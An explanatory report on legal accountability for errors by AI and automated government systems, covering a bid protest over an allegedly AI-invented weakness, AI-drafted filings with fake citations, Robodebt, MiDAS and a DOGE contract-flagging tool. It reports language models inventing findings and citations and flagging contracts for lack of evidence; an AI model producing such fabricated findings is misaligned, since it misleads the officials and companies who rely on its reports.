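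TRAX also challenged several of Southwest Range's strengths, and GAO checked those it discussed against the bids. The Army had praised Southwest Range for proposing to keep all the existing staff, but TRAX pointed to a 97% figure in its competitor's bid. GAO found that this figure described the start of the previous contract in December 2019, and that Southwest Range did propose to retain everyone for the new one. The Army had also praised Southwest Range's short chain of command. TRAX claimed that its own was shorter because its management office would work fewer hours. But the organization charts showed that several of TRAX's departments reported to a deputy before the program manager, while Southwest Range's reported to the program manager directly.

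GAO applied the same prejudice test to past performance. TRAX said the Army had wrongly given Southwest Range credit for work by related companies. GAO did not need to decide whether that was true, because the official's comparison had relied on one contract from each bidder and had cited none of the disputed work. GAO also rejected a claim that Southwest Range would be testing its own affiliates' products.

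GAO's decision does not mention AI in its main text or footnotes, so GAO made no finding about whether AI or people produced the mistaken weakness.

TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026, asking the court to order a new evaluation and a new award decision. According to Washington Technology, TRAX alleges in its complaint that the Army's AI invented material several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than its competitor's. TRAX also argues that removing the false weakness could have changed the award, given the $29.4 million difference in price.

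The Army has said that the source selection authority did not use AI to evaluate the bids. But Federal News Network reports that, according to TRAX, the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. TRAX considers this crucial because it says the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings. The Army declined to comment to reporters on the lawsuit, and the court does not appear to have published a ruling as of early December 2026.

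There is little evidence that AI fabricated the weakness. TRAX itself told GAO that the word "mirroring" was in its bid, though in another section. A language model could have attached the word to the wrong part of the bid and built a criticism around it, but so could an evaluator working from hurried notes. The Army's records could show which happened, but TRAX says the Army never explained how the mistake occurred.

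The Army could avoid explaining the finding because it had conceded the error. In the dispute over intelligence analysts at U.S. Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency defended a similar finding and had to show where it came from. GAO held that an agency without documents to support its evaluation "bears the risk that its determinations will be considered unsupported", as SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* quotes it. Once an agency admits that a finding is wrong, it no longer has to support it, and the parties argue instead about whether the finding mattered. An agency that suspects its agent invented a weakness so has a good tactical reason to concede the error early.

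### What a protester has to prove

A company can defeat a finding that has no basis in its bid without proving that the agency used AI. Proof of AI use matters when the findings look sound but the company claims that no official exercised judgment, as TRAX does about Southwest Range's strengths. GAO found that the bid supported the strengths it examined, so TRAX's best remaining argument about them is that AI determined which features counted as strengths and nobody reconsidered the result.

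Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that agencies now "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI produced. This overstates the current law. American courts presume that officials did their jobs properly, and a protester must produce evidence to overcome that presumption. The burden is heaviest when a company accuses officials of bad faith. TRAX at first told GAO that the chair of the evaluation board was biased against it, then withdrew the claim.

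A protester can allege that evaluators relied too heavily on an agent without accusing them of bad faith, since they may have trusted it sincerely. But the presumption still helps the agency. If the source selection authority writes "I compared the bids", a judge will normally believe it unless something in the record suggests otherwise. Evidence that the official approved a long draft within minutes would help a protester far more than an expert's opinion that a chatbot seems to have written it.

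To get such evidence, the company may have to ask the court to expand the record, which the court allows sparingly. In *Axiom Resource Management v. United States* (2009), the federal appeals court that hears these cases held that judges should add outside evidence only when they cannot review the decision effectively without it. Rushing expects revealing disclosures if TRAX's lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. That may be too hopeful, because courts usually decide bid protests on the agency's documents, with little or no questioning of witnesses.

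A protester may do better to argue that the record is incomplete. If the board worked from an agent's draft findings, those drafts are not outside evidence, and a court can order the agency to supply what its officials actually considered. The plaintiffs in the humanities-grants lawsuit used this argument to obtain a spreadsheet that the government had left out. The protester must give the judge a specific reason to think that such drafts exist, which is hard for a company that does not know what the agency withheld. A notice in the solicitation, an entry in the agency's AI inventory or an evasive answer at the debriefing could provide that reason.

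Judges can also allow an official to be questioned when the documents do not explain a decision. In *Impresa Construzioni v. United States* (2001), the same appeals court let a company question a contracting officer who had found a competitor responsible, despite its alleged links to organized crime, without explaining why. TRAX could cite the case to ask only whether the evaluation board used AI, which would intrude on officials much less than asking how they reasoned.

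Agencies would avoid some of these disputes if they told bidders how they were using AI. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that using AI for compliance checks is different from using it to evaluate proposals. He expects companies to ask agencies about their use of AI in advance, and predicts that agencies will disclose "a little bit, but not a lot".

### Judging an error by its effect

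Agencies can make a strong case that the law should treat an agent's error like any other. No large evaluation is free of mistakes, and if every mistake reopened a competition, the public would pay for the delay and the winner could lose a contract through no fault of its own. A special rule for AI could also mean that when two agencies made the same harmless mistake about a company's staffing, only the one that had used an agent would have to start again. That would give agencies a reason to conceal their use of agents.

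American law already supports this view. In *System Studies & Simulation v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court refused to presume prejudice even when the agency had acted irrationally. The company challenging the award must still show that it had a substantial chance of winning the contract without the error.

An error is more likely to change an award when the competition was close. In the Central Command case, one unsupported criticism could have decided the award because so little else separated the two companies. By contrast, if the Army had deleted TRAX's weakness, Southwest Range would still have had five significant strengths to TRAX's one, with four ordinary strengths each.

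In the help desk example, prejudice would be easy to show if the agent had overlooked Company A's night cover, because the official paid $1.5 million more mainly to get night cover. If the agent had instead invented a flaw in Company A's security paperwork, but the official had not relied on that finding, the award would probably stand.

GAO's method has two flaws when an agent is involved. GAO relied on the official's written explanation to decide whether the weakness assigned to TRAX's proposal had mattered. That is reasonable when the official wrote the explanation, since people generally mention what persuaded them. If an agent drafted it, the official may have been influenced by a weakness that the text doesn't mention. The Army denies that its source selection authority used AI to evaluate the bids, so an agent may not have drafted the explanation at White Sands. GAO also did not consider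 whether TRAX's rating for continuity of operations would have risen from Good to Outstanding without the weakness.

The other problem is that a single error may be evidence of others. A careless human evaluator who misreads one page may have read the rest correctly. But if an agent drafted every finding and nobody checked them, a false finding about TRAX is also a reason to doubt the strengths credited to Southwest Range. TRAX could not check those strengths at the debriefing because it had no right to see its competitor's bid.

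A rough calculation shows how much one error should count as evidence that nobody checked the findings. The Army's comparison listed 15 strengths and weaknesses for the two companies. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that 1% of findings are wrong when people check them and 5% when nobody does, and that errors are independent. The chance of exactly one error in 15 is then about 13% with checking and 37% without, so a single error is nearly three times as likely if nobody checked.

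That much evidence would justify asking an agency whether an agent drafted the findings and who reviewed them, but not canceling an award, since careful boards make mistakes too. The agencies are therefore right that a reviewer choosing a remedy should judge an error by its effect. The reviewer still needs to know how the error arose before deciding that it was the only one, so an agency that admits a finding was false should have to produce the records of how the board reached its other findings.

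### Review in the European Union and Britain

European law gives losing bidders time to challenge an award before the authority signs the contract. Under the Remedies Directive (89/665), an authority that announces its decision electronically must usually wait at least ten days before signing. If a company applies to the national review body in time, the authority cannot sign until that body has ruled, either on the award or on whether the authority may proceed. The company can thus contest a false finding before the winner starts work, whereas ATP had to challenge an award that the Air Force was already carrying out.

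EU law requires review to be open to any company that had an interest in the contract and that the alleged breach has harmed or risks harming. This condition is easier to meet than the American test, which requires a substantial chance of winning the contract, although national rules differ and a company may have to prove more to win damages. European courts also leave technical judgments largely to the authority. When the EU's own institutions buy something, its General Court looks for a manifest error of assessment, which is one plain enough to make the evaluation untenable. A company could meet that test by showing that the agent invented a weakness in its bid, but not by showing only that a score was debatable.

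In England, companies bring claims in the High Court. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a company generally has 30 days to start a claim from when it knew, or should have known, that it had one. If it starts the claim and notifies the authority before the eight-working-day waiting period ends, the authority must not sign the contract until the claim ends or a judge lifts the suspension. A judge can set an award aside or grant damages, which may include lost profit.

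English trial judges can also examine an evaluation much more closely than GAO does. In *Energysolutions v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2016), a consortium had narrowly lost a contract to dismantle old nuclear sites. The judge heard from the evaluators, went through disputed scores one at a time, corrected those that were manifestly wrong, and concluded the consortium should have won. The authority later paid nearly £100 million to settle with the consortium's members.

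In a trial like that, a lawyer could ask each evaluator whether an agent had written their comments. TRAX has been unable to get an answer to that question about the Army's board. But a trial is slower and much more expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford it. No court or review body in Britain or the EU appears to have published a ruling on an evaluation that an AI agent drafted, so it is unclear how readily judges there would infer from one invented finding that others were unreliable.

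### Protests with invented citations

Companies also use AI to write their protests, and some have filed the results unchecked. Burr & Forman says its partner David Timm has identified many GAO filings with invented legal and factual citations. An invented citation wastes the time of everyone who has to look for it, including lawyers for the agency and the winning company.

GAO at first issued warnings to protesters who cited decisions that do not exist. In May 2025 it told Raven Investigations & Security Consulting, which had protested without a lawyer, that such citations could lead to sanctions. That September it dismissed a protest by Oready, a company whose filings had repeatedly contained them.

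Dismissal is a severe response, but a company can easily avoid it. GAO publishes its decisions, so anyone can check in minutes whether a case exists and what it held. A false statement about the evaluation takes longer to expose because the documents are usually under a protective order, so the company's lawyers should trace every factual claim to a page of the agency's report.

AI can still help a small company that cannot pay a lawyer to compare a debriefing with a 300-page proposal. The safest use for Company A would be to have it search the company's bid for every mention of night cover. An employee could then open those pages, confirm what they offer and quote them in the protest. The protest would need few legal citations to show that the agency had missed them.

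## What happened when earlier government systems made errors

A company that finds a false weakness in its evaluation can hire a lawyer, protest within days and get a decision from GAO within 100 days. Few of the people harmed by government software in the 2010s could do anything similar. Automated systems in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands wrongly billed benefit recipients, cut disabled people's care and put teachers' jobs at risk. Courts and inquiries have examined these systems in far more detail than anyone has yet examined an AI agent's evaluation of bids, although none of the systems used a language model and some did little more than arithmetic.

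### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with income figures that employers had sent to the tax office, which often covered a whole year. The program, which became known as Robodebt, spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the average as the person's income in every fortnight. If the average was higher than the reported income, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who could not explain or did not reply could receive a bill.

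To simplify the real rules, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on the benefit | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
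| Benefit due | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment in each fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging assigned half her wages to months when she earned nothing. It is reliable for people with steady pay all year, but people who need a benefit for part of a year seldom have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, told ANU Reporter that when he warned about the averaging in 2017, he thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

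The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out the calculation in Deanna Amato's case. Amato worked for a café company throughout the 2011–12 financial year, began studying full-time in February 2012 and received student support from that April. The department divided her annual earnings of A$24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight. It replaced the income she had reported with that figure and concluded that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty.

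Officials took part in this decision. They had instructions to search Amato's file for an explanation and to try twice to phone her, but they were not allowed to rely on the income she had reported at the time unless she could verify it in a conversation. If they could not reach her, they were to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough to establish a debt. In February 2018 a compliance officer made two unanswered calls, recorded that the checks were complete and raised the debt, all within about 27 hours.

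The department's letters went to an address that Amato had left in 2014. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she complained, an official carried out a "quality compliance check", found a mistake in the dates and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but still used averaging.

Amato sued in June 2019. The department then asked her old employer for information, received it within a week, and used it to calculate that she had been overpaid A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid A$486.64 in two others. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019). The court's order, which The Canberra Times quotes, stated that "no probative material" supported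 the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. The department had therefore failed to connect the facts it had to its conclusion, a connection that American courts also require agencies to make.

### Why Robodebt lasted and who answered for it

The government was warned before the program started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterward did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later found that Morrison "chose not to inquire" why the advice had changed. The Federal Court of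 Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reproduces that finding.

Once the program was running, an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on benefits, and that officials tell senior staff about such decisions. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found it disheartening that neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman had hindered the program, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA.

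The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In that judgment, the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the program was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

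In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. People who paid a false debt can usually take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Relatives of someone who died can also claim if a false debt materially contributed to the death and the relatives became mentally ill as a result. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, almost nine years after the averaging stopped.

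The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the false debts and the two settlements, so it probably includes money the government never collected. The settlements alone come to at most A$660.5 million. Either way, the program did not deliver what Cabinet had expected. Ministers had approved it as the main part of a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

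Individuals were held accountable for much less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Morrison, who had since been prime minister. Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reports that the NACC at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions. The NACC later reversed that decision, and its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of the six. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that Morrison was not one of them.

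The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell had acted corruptly by misleading officials of another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had done so by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It did not find either official corrupt for designing the program badly or failing to check its results. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the federal police and the other bodies that received referrals have also finished their investigations.

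### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia and automated accusations of fraud. Its system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), began handling claims in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules:

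1. MiDAS compared employers' records with a person's claims and flagged any discrepancy.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and others had 14.
3. If the person did not reply, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the person chose certain answers, even if they also denied any intent.
4. It sent a notice demanding the benefits back, with a penalty of two to four times that amount.
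5. If the person neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it arranged to seize tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account after her benefits ended. More than a year later, the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

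MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by the time the agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Staff had told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and the state's auditor general had criticized it. That September, the U.S. Department of Labor warned the agency that an automated system could not decide whether someone had committed fraud. The director replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

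The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a first review of 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided by itself. The Associated Press (2017) reported the figure when the state reassigned the director. A fuller review then covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The State of Michigan reported that it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Together, these were about 44,000 cases, or 70%, which matches the total in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The cases involved 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), although that article wrongly applies the 85% rate to all of them.

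A reversal did not always mean that the person had reported everything correctly. Kristen Mendyk, who sued alongside Cahoo, accepted that she had misstated her wages but said it was a mistake. The 44% figure is still a serious warning about human review, because the investigators failed to catch many false accusations. The cases that reached them may have differed from the rest, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure exactly how much they helped. In an interim report on these cases, the State of Michigan (2017) found that 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year.

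The logs also contradicted an agency witness, who testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk. MiDAS wrote "batch" beside any step it took automatically, and that word appeared beside the key steps in Mendyk's cases. Those steps took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency that claims its evaluators reviewed an AI agent's findings could face the same kind of evidence.

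Refunds alone did not compensate people for the harm. The agency billed Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014 and took his tax refund the following June, even though he had appealed on time. Three months later it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and eventually returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the state constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenting justices thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed courts to award damages, but would have refused them in this case.

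The state then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The state had treated many more people the same way, but an earlier ruling had limited the case to those from whom it first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Others had lost their claims by missing a deadline, some before they knew they had been accused.

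### Whether contractors had to answer

Cahoo and four others also sued two companies that helped create MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project, and FAST Enterprises built the software. Both argued that the agency had made all the decisions. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against them before trial. The ruling shows that this kind of work can expose a contractor to a lawsuit, though it did not find either company liable.

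CSG had helped write the request for proposals, which required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention". CSG had also recommended averaging people's earnings when better information was missing, and changing a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The judge considered it foreseeable that the agency would follow its expert's advice.

Some of CSG's advice would have protected claimants, but the agency did not adopt it. CSG proposed a clearer questionnaire and wanted an examiner to review the computer's recommended decisions. Even under CSG's design, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval only when disagreeing with the computer. An evaluation board could make the same mistake by asking its members to justify rejecting an agent's finding but not accepting one.

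FAST had a stronger defense because the agency had supplied the logic trees. But FAST had configured almost all of MiDAS, and its contract made it responsible for producing notices that met legal delivery requirements. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith, but the judge compared this to the "just following orders" defense and rejected it. The court quoted a line from an earlier appeal, "MiDAS did not create itself," in answer to the argument that the law reaches only people and not software.

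In 2023, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted two of the agency's leaders qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The remaining plaintiffs were accused through MiDAS only after their benefits had ended, and they received notices and a right to appeal before the state took any money. The court found no earlier case that would have made clear to the officials that this was unlawful. The claims against the two companies were still pending then, ten years after MiDAS began.

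### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013, it used a model that learned from past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials did not know why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the score reflected a real problem or only the applicant's nationality.

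The score caused only part of the harm. Investigators also treated parents as suspects because of the childcare agencies they used. The authority applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its entire allowance for the year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and those the authority labeled deliberate offenders could not get an ordinary payment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but officials would still have punished minor mistakes in the applications they examined.

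A lawyer for some of the parents, two newspaper and television reporters and a few members of parliament pieced the story together over several years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021. The resignation had limited political consequences, since an election was due two months later and Rutte also led the next government.

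The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and it has recognized more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. The Dutch data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the state was immune from prosecution.

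### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed. The state then introduced a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. In *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), the journalist Colin Lecher describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the reduction or change it.

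The formula also contained programming errors. Lecher reports that a contractor's version did not properly account for diabetes, which emerged when the formula's designer testified in court. The state later found that cerebral palsy was also coded incorrectly, an error that affected hundreds of people. People receiving care could not have detected either mistake from a letter that gave only their new number of hours.

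In the main state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that barred the department from using the formula for the people who had sued. The department had probably broken the state's rulemaking law by failing to tell the public properly that a formula would replace nurses' judgment. A county judge made the ban permanent the next year. The courts required Arkansas to announce the formula and allow public comment before adopting it, but did not require the state to prove that the formula was fair.

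Around 2011, Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. When they asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In 2016 the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who brought the case for about 4,000 people, has said the state discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

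Idaho agreed to develop a new formula. The ruling required the state both to explain each budget and to have a sound basis for it. A clear explanation of the old formula would have satisfied only the first requirement.

### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used a statistical system to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and the district could dismiss teachers who scored badly. SAS Institute, which ran the system and was also a defendant in the Michigan lawsuit, kept its source code and methods secret even from the district, so nobody in Houston could recalculate a teacher's score.

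The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 Judge Stephen Smith let its main claim go to trial. He reasoned that teachers could not defend their jobs against a score they had no way to check. Scores were also difficult to correct because each depended on data about other teachers, so changing one could change many others. But Smith rejected the union's argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use. Under that reasoning, a district may use an imperfect measure if the people affected can check whether the district applied it correctly.

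Smith did not order SAS to reveal its methods. He wrote that if a public body bases important decisions on a secret formula, the remedy is to stop the practice while keeping the formula secret. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify, and it paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Error | People affected | Who exposed it | Duty that failed | Who answered |
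|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treated average income as actual income | About 433,000 | Amato and other claimants, then the Royal Commission | To have evidence for each debt and act on tribunal rulings | The government paid settlements; two officials found corrupt but not prosecuted |
| MiDAS | Treated silence as fraud | 49,910 in the cases reviewed, most of them wrongly accused | Agency staff, auditors, federal officials and claimants | To examine each case and explain the accusation | The state paid refunds and damages; the director lost her post |
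| Dutch childcare benefits | Used nationality to score risk; punished small mistakes severely | More than 40,000 recognized parents | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | To treat people equally and proportionately | The government resigned and paid compensation |
| Arkansas | Coded some illnesses wrongly | Hundreds by the coding error, thousands by the formula | People receiving care and their lawyers | To announce the formula and invite comments | The state had to abandon the formula |
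| Idaho | Set budgets from unreliable data | About 4,000 | People receiving care and their lawyers | To explain each cut and have a sound basis for it | The state agreed to build a new formula |
| Houston | Relied on scores nobody could check | Teachers across the district | The teachers' union | To let teachers check and contest a score | The district changed its policy and paid legal costs |

In every case the public body paid or changed its practice, but individual officials faced few lasting consequences. Scholars have offered several explanations for this pattern.

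### Whether the comparison holds for bid evaluation

An agent that evaluates bids errs differently from all these systems. Robodebt made the same mistake each time, so anyone who understood Amato's case understood the others. Once Australia's government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it had to reconsider hundreds of thousands of debts. An agent might invent a weakness in one bid and overlook a page in the next. If Company A proves that the agent missed the company's night cover, GAO can reopen the help-desk award, but other agencies' awards will stand. A lawsuit on behalf of all bidders would be hard to bring because each would have to prove a different error.

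The difference is smaller than it looks, because many agencies may use the same model with similar instructions. If that model cannot read color-coded staffing charts, it will harm every company that uses those charts. An agency could find such a pattern by comparing, across purchases, the errors its evaluators correct, much as Michigan found the averaged wages by reviewing thousands of files together.

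Bidders are also better placed than benefit recipients to challenge a wrong decision, partly because they have lawyers and partly because they hear the result promptly. Cahoo's bill arrived nearly two years after her benefits had ended. But a bidder can lose because of an error in someone else's evaluation. Company A cannot check a strength that the agent invented for Company B in the way that Amato could check her debt against her own payslips.

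Some of these legal rulings do not carry over to procurement. Ledgerwood won because the Arkansas formula was a general rule for everyone in the program, and instructions written for one purchase are not a general rule. The Michigan damages cases involved money that the state took from people, but American courts seldom treat a contract that a company hoped to win as its property. A losing bidder would therefore find it difficult to sue an AI vendor as Cahoo sued CSG and FAST.

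The lesson about human review does carry over, because it does not depend on whether errors are uniform. The officer in Amato's case followed every step but used only the material that the instructions allowed. The later quality check repeated the calculation more carefully but missed the real mistake, which only the employer's information revealed. In a bid evaluation, the bid is the equivalent of that information, so a second official who rereads the agent's findings without opening the bid can miss a mistake in the same way.

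MiDAS also treated missing information as proof. When people didn't answer its questionnaire, it found them guilty of fraud, although they might never have seen the questionnaire. An AI agent makes a similar mistake when it fails to find a staffing schedule in a bid and reports that the company offers no night cover. Evaluators should record the schedule as "not found" until someone has searched the bid.

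Both Amato and Bauserman had information that would have prevented the error, but the government acted before considering it. A bidder likewise knows where its proposal makes each promise. If the agency negotiates, it must raise any significant weakness, and the bidder can point to the relevant page. Without negotiations, the bidder first learns of a false finding after losing. An agency that relies on an AI agent for its findings therefore has a good reason to negotiate, even though this takes longer.

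Smith's answer to trade secrecy should be easier to apply to bids than to teachers' scores. Under a protective order, a vendor could show the agent's instructions and output to a bidder's outside lawyers without publishing its methods. If the vendor refuses, the agency can stop using the tool for decisions it may have to defend, as in the Houston settlement.

The department running Robodebt lost individual tribunal cases for years and kept using the same method, partly because nobody with the power to stop it had to look at the losses together. Bid protests can follow a similar pattern. When an agency quietly corrects an award after a protest, the contracting officer may know that the agent invented a weakness in a proposal, while another office keeps using the same agent with the same instructions. An agency could prevent this by requiring contracting officers to report every such correction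 to whoever approved the agent, and by giving that person the authority to suspend it.

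## Using language models to cancel contracts and grants

None of those older systems used a language model, but in the spring of 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used one to pick out contracts at one federal agency and grants at another for cancellation. President Trump had created DOGE, a White House unit, that January to cut spending. An executive order of February 26 gave agencies 30 days to review their existing contracts and grants and to end or change them where appropriate. Each tool put fixed questions to a model about one award at a time, and people assembled the answers, so neither tool was a full agent.

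### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE sent Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. According to ProPublica (2025), Lavingia started on March 17 and wrote a first version of the tool the next day with AI's help. The tool labeled a contract "MUNCHABLE" if the department could supposedly do without it.

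The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract facts such as the supplier and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was munchable. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department was already paying for. The opening pages of a contract contain little more than summary information, so the model often had to judge a service without a proper description of it.

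ProPublica published parts of the instructions, which ranked services by their distance from patients. The model had to spare direct care, such as bedside nursing, and flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care". It also had to flag work that employees could easily take over, including call centers and basic IT support. A help-desk contract like Company B's would probably have been labeled munchable, however useful its night cover was to the staff.

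Some of the model's instructions conflicted. It was told to spare maintenance of critical medical equipment but to flag "healthcare technology management", which is the industry's name for much the same work. It flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that this was far removed from clinical care. It also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. For that contract, it marked every field "not found", then gave the lack of evidence that the contract was essential as the reason for flagging it. Michigan's unemployment system had made a similar mistake when it treated a failure to respond as fraud.

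Lavingia and colleagues revised the instructions after seeing errors, but every correction that ProPublica found dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, and such corrections can only make a tool flag more. A stronger model would have followed the instructions better, but it still could not have read the pages left out of its input.

The model also misstated contract values. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it copied an irrelevant number. The correct values were already in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

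### What happened to the flagged contracts

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the tool's list. Those two dozen included contracts for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research and for blood analysis for a VA study. The cancellations cannot all be attributed to AI, because DOGE had begun picking out contracts before Lavingia arrived and nobody has published the full overlap between the flagged and canceled contracts.

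The department said that its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before canceling or shrinking it. Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review", and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. If only 600 contracts had ended, officials had not acted on at least 1,400 of the flags. That gives this account some support, though officials may not have reached those flags yet.

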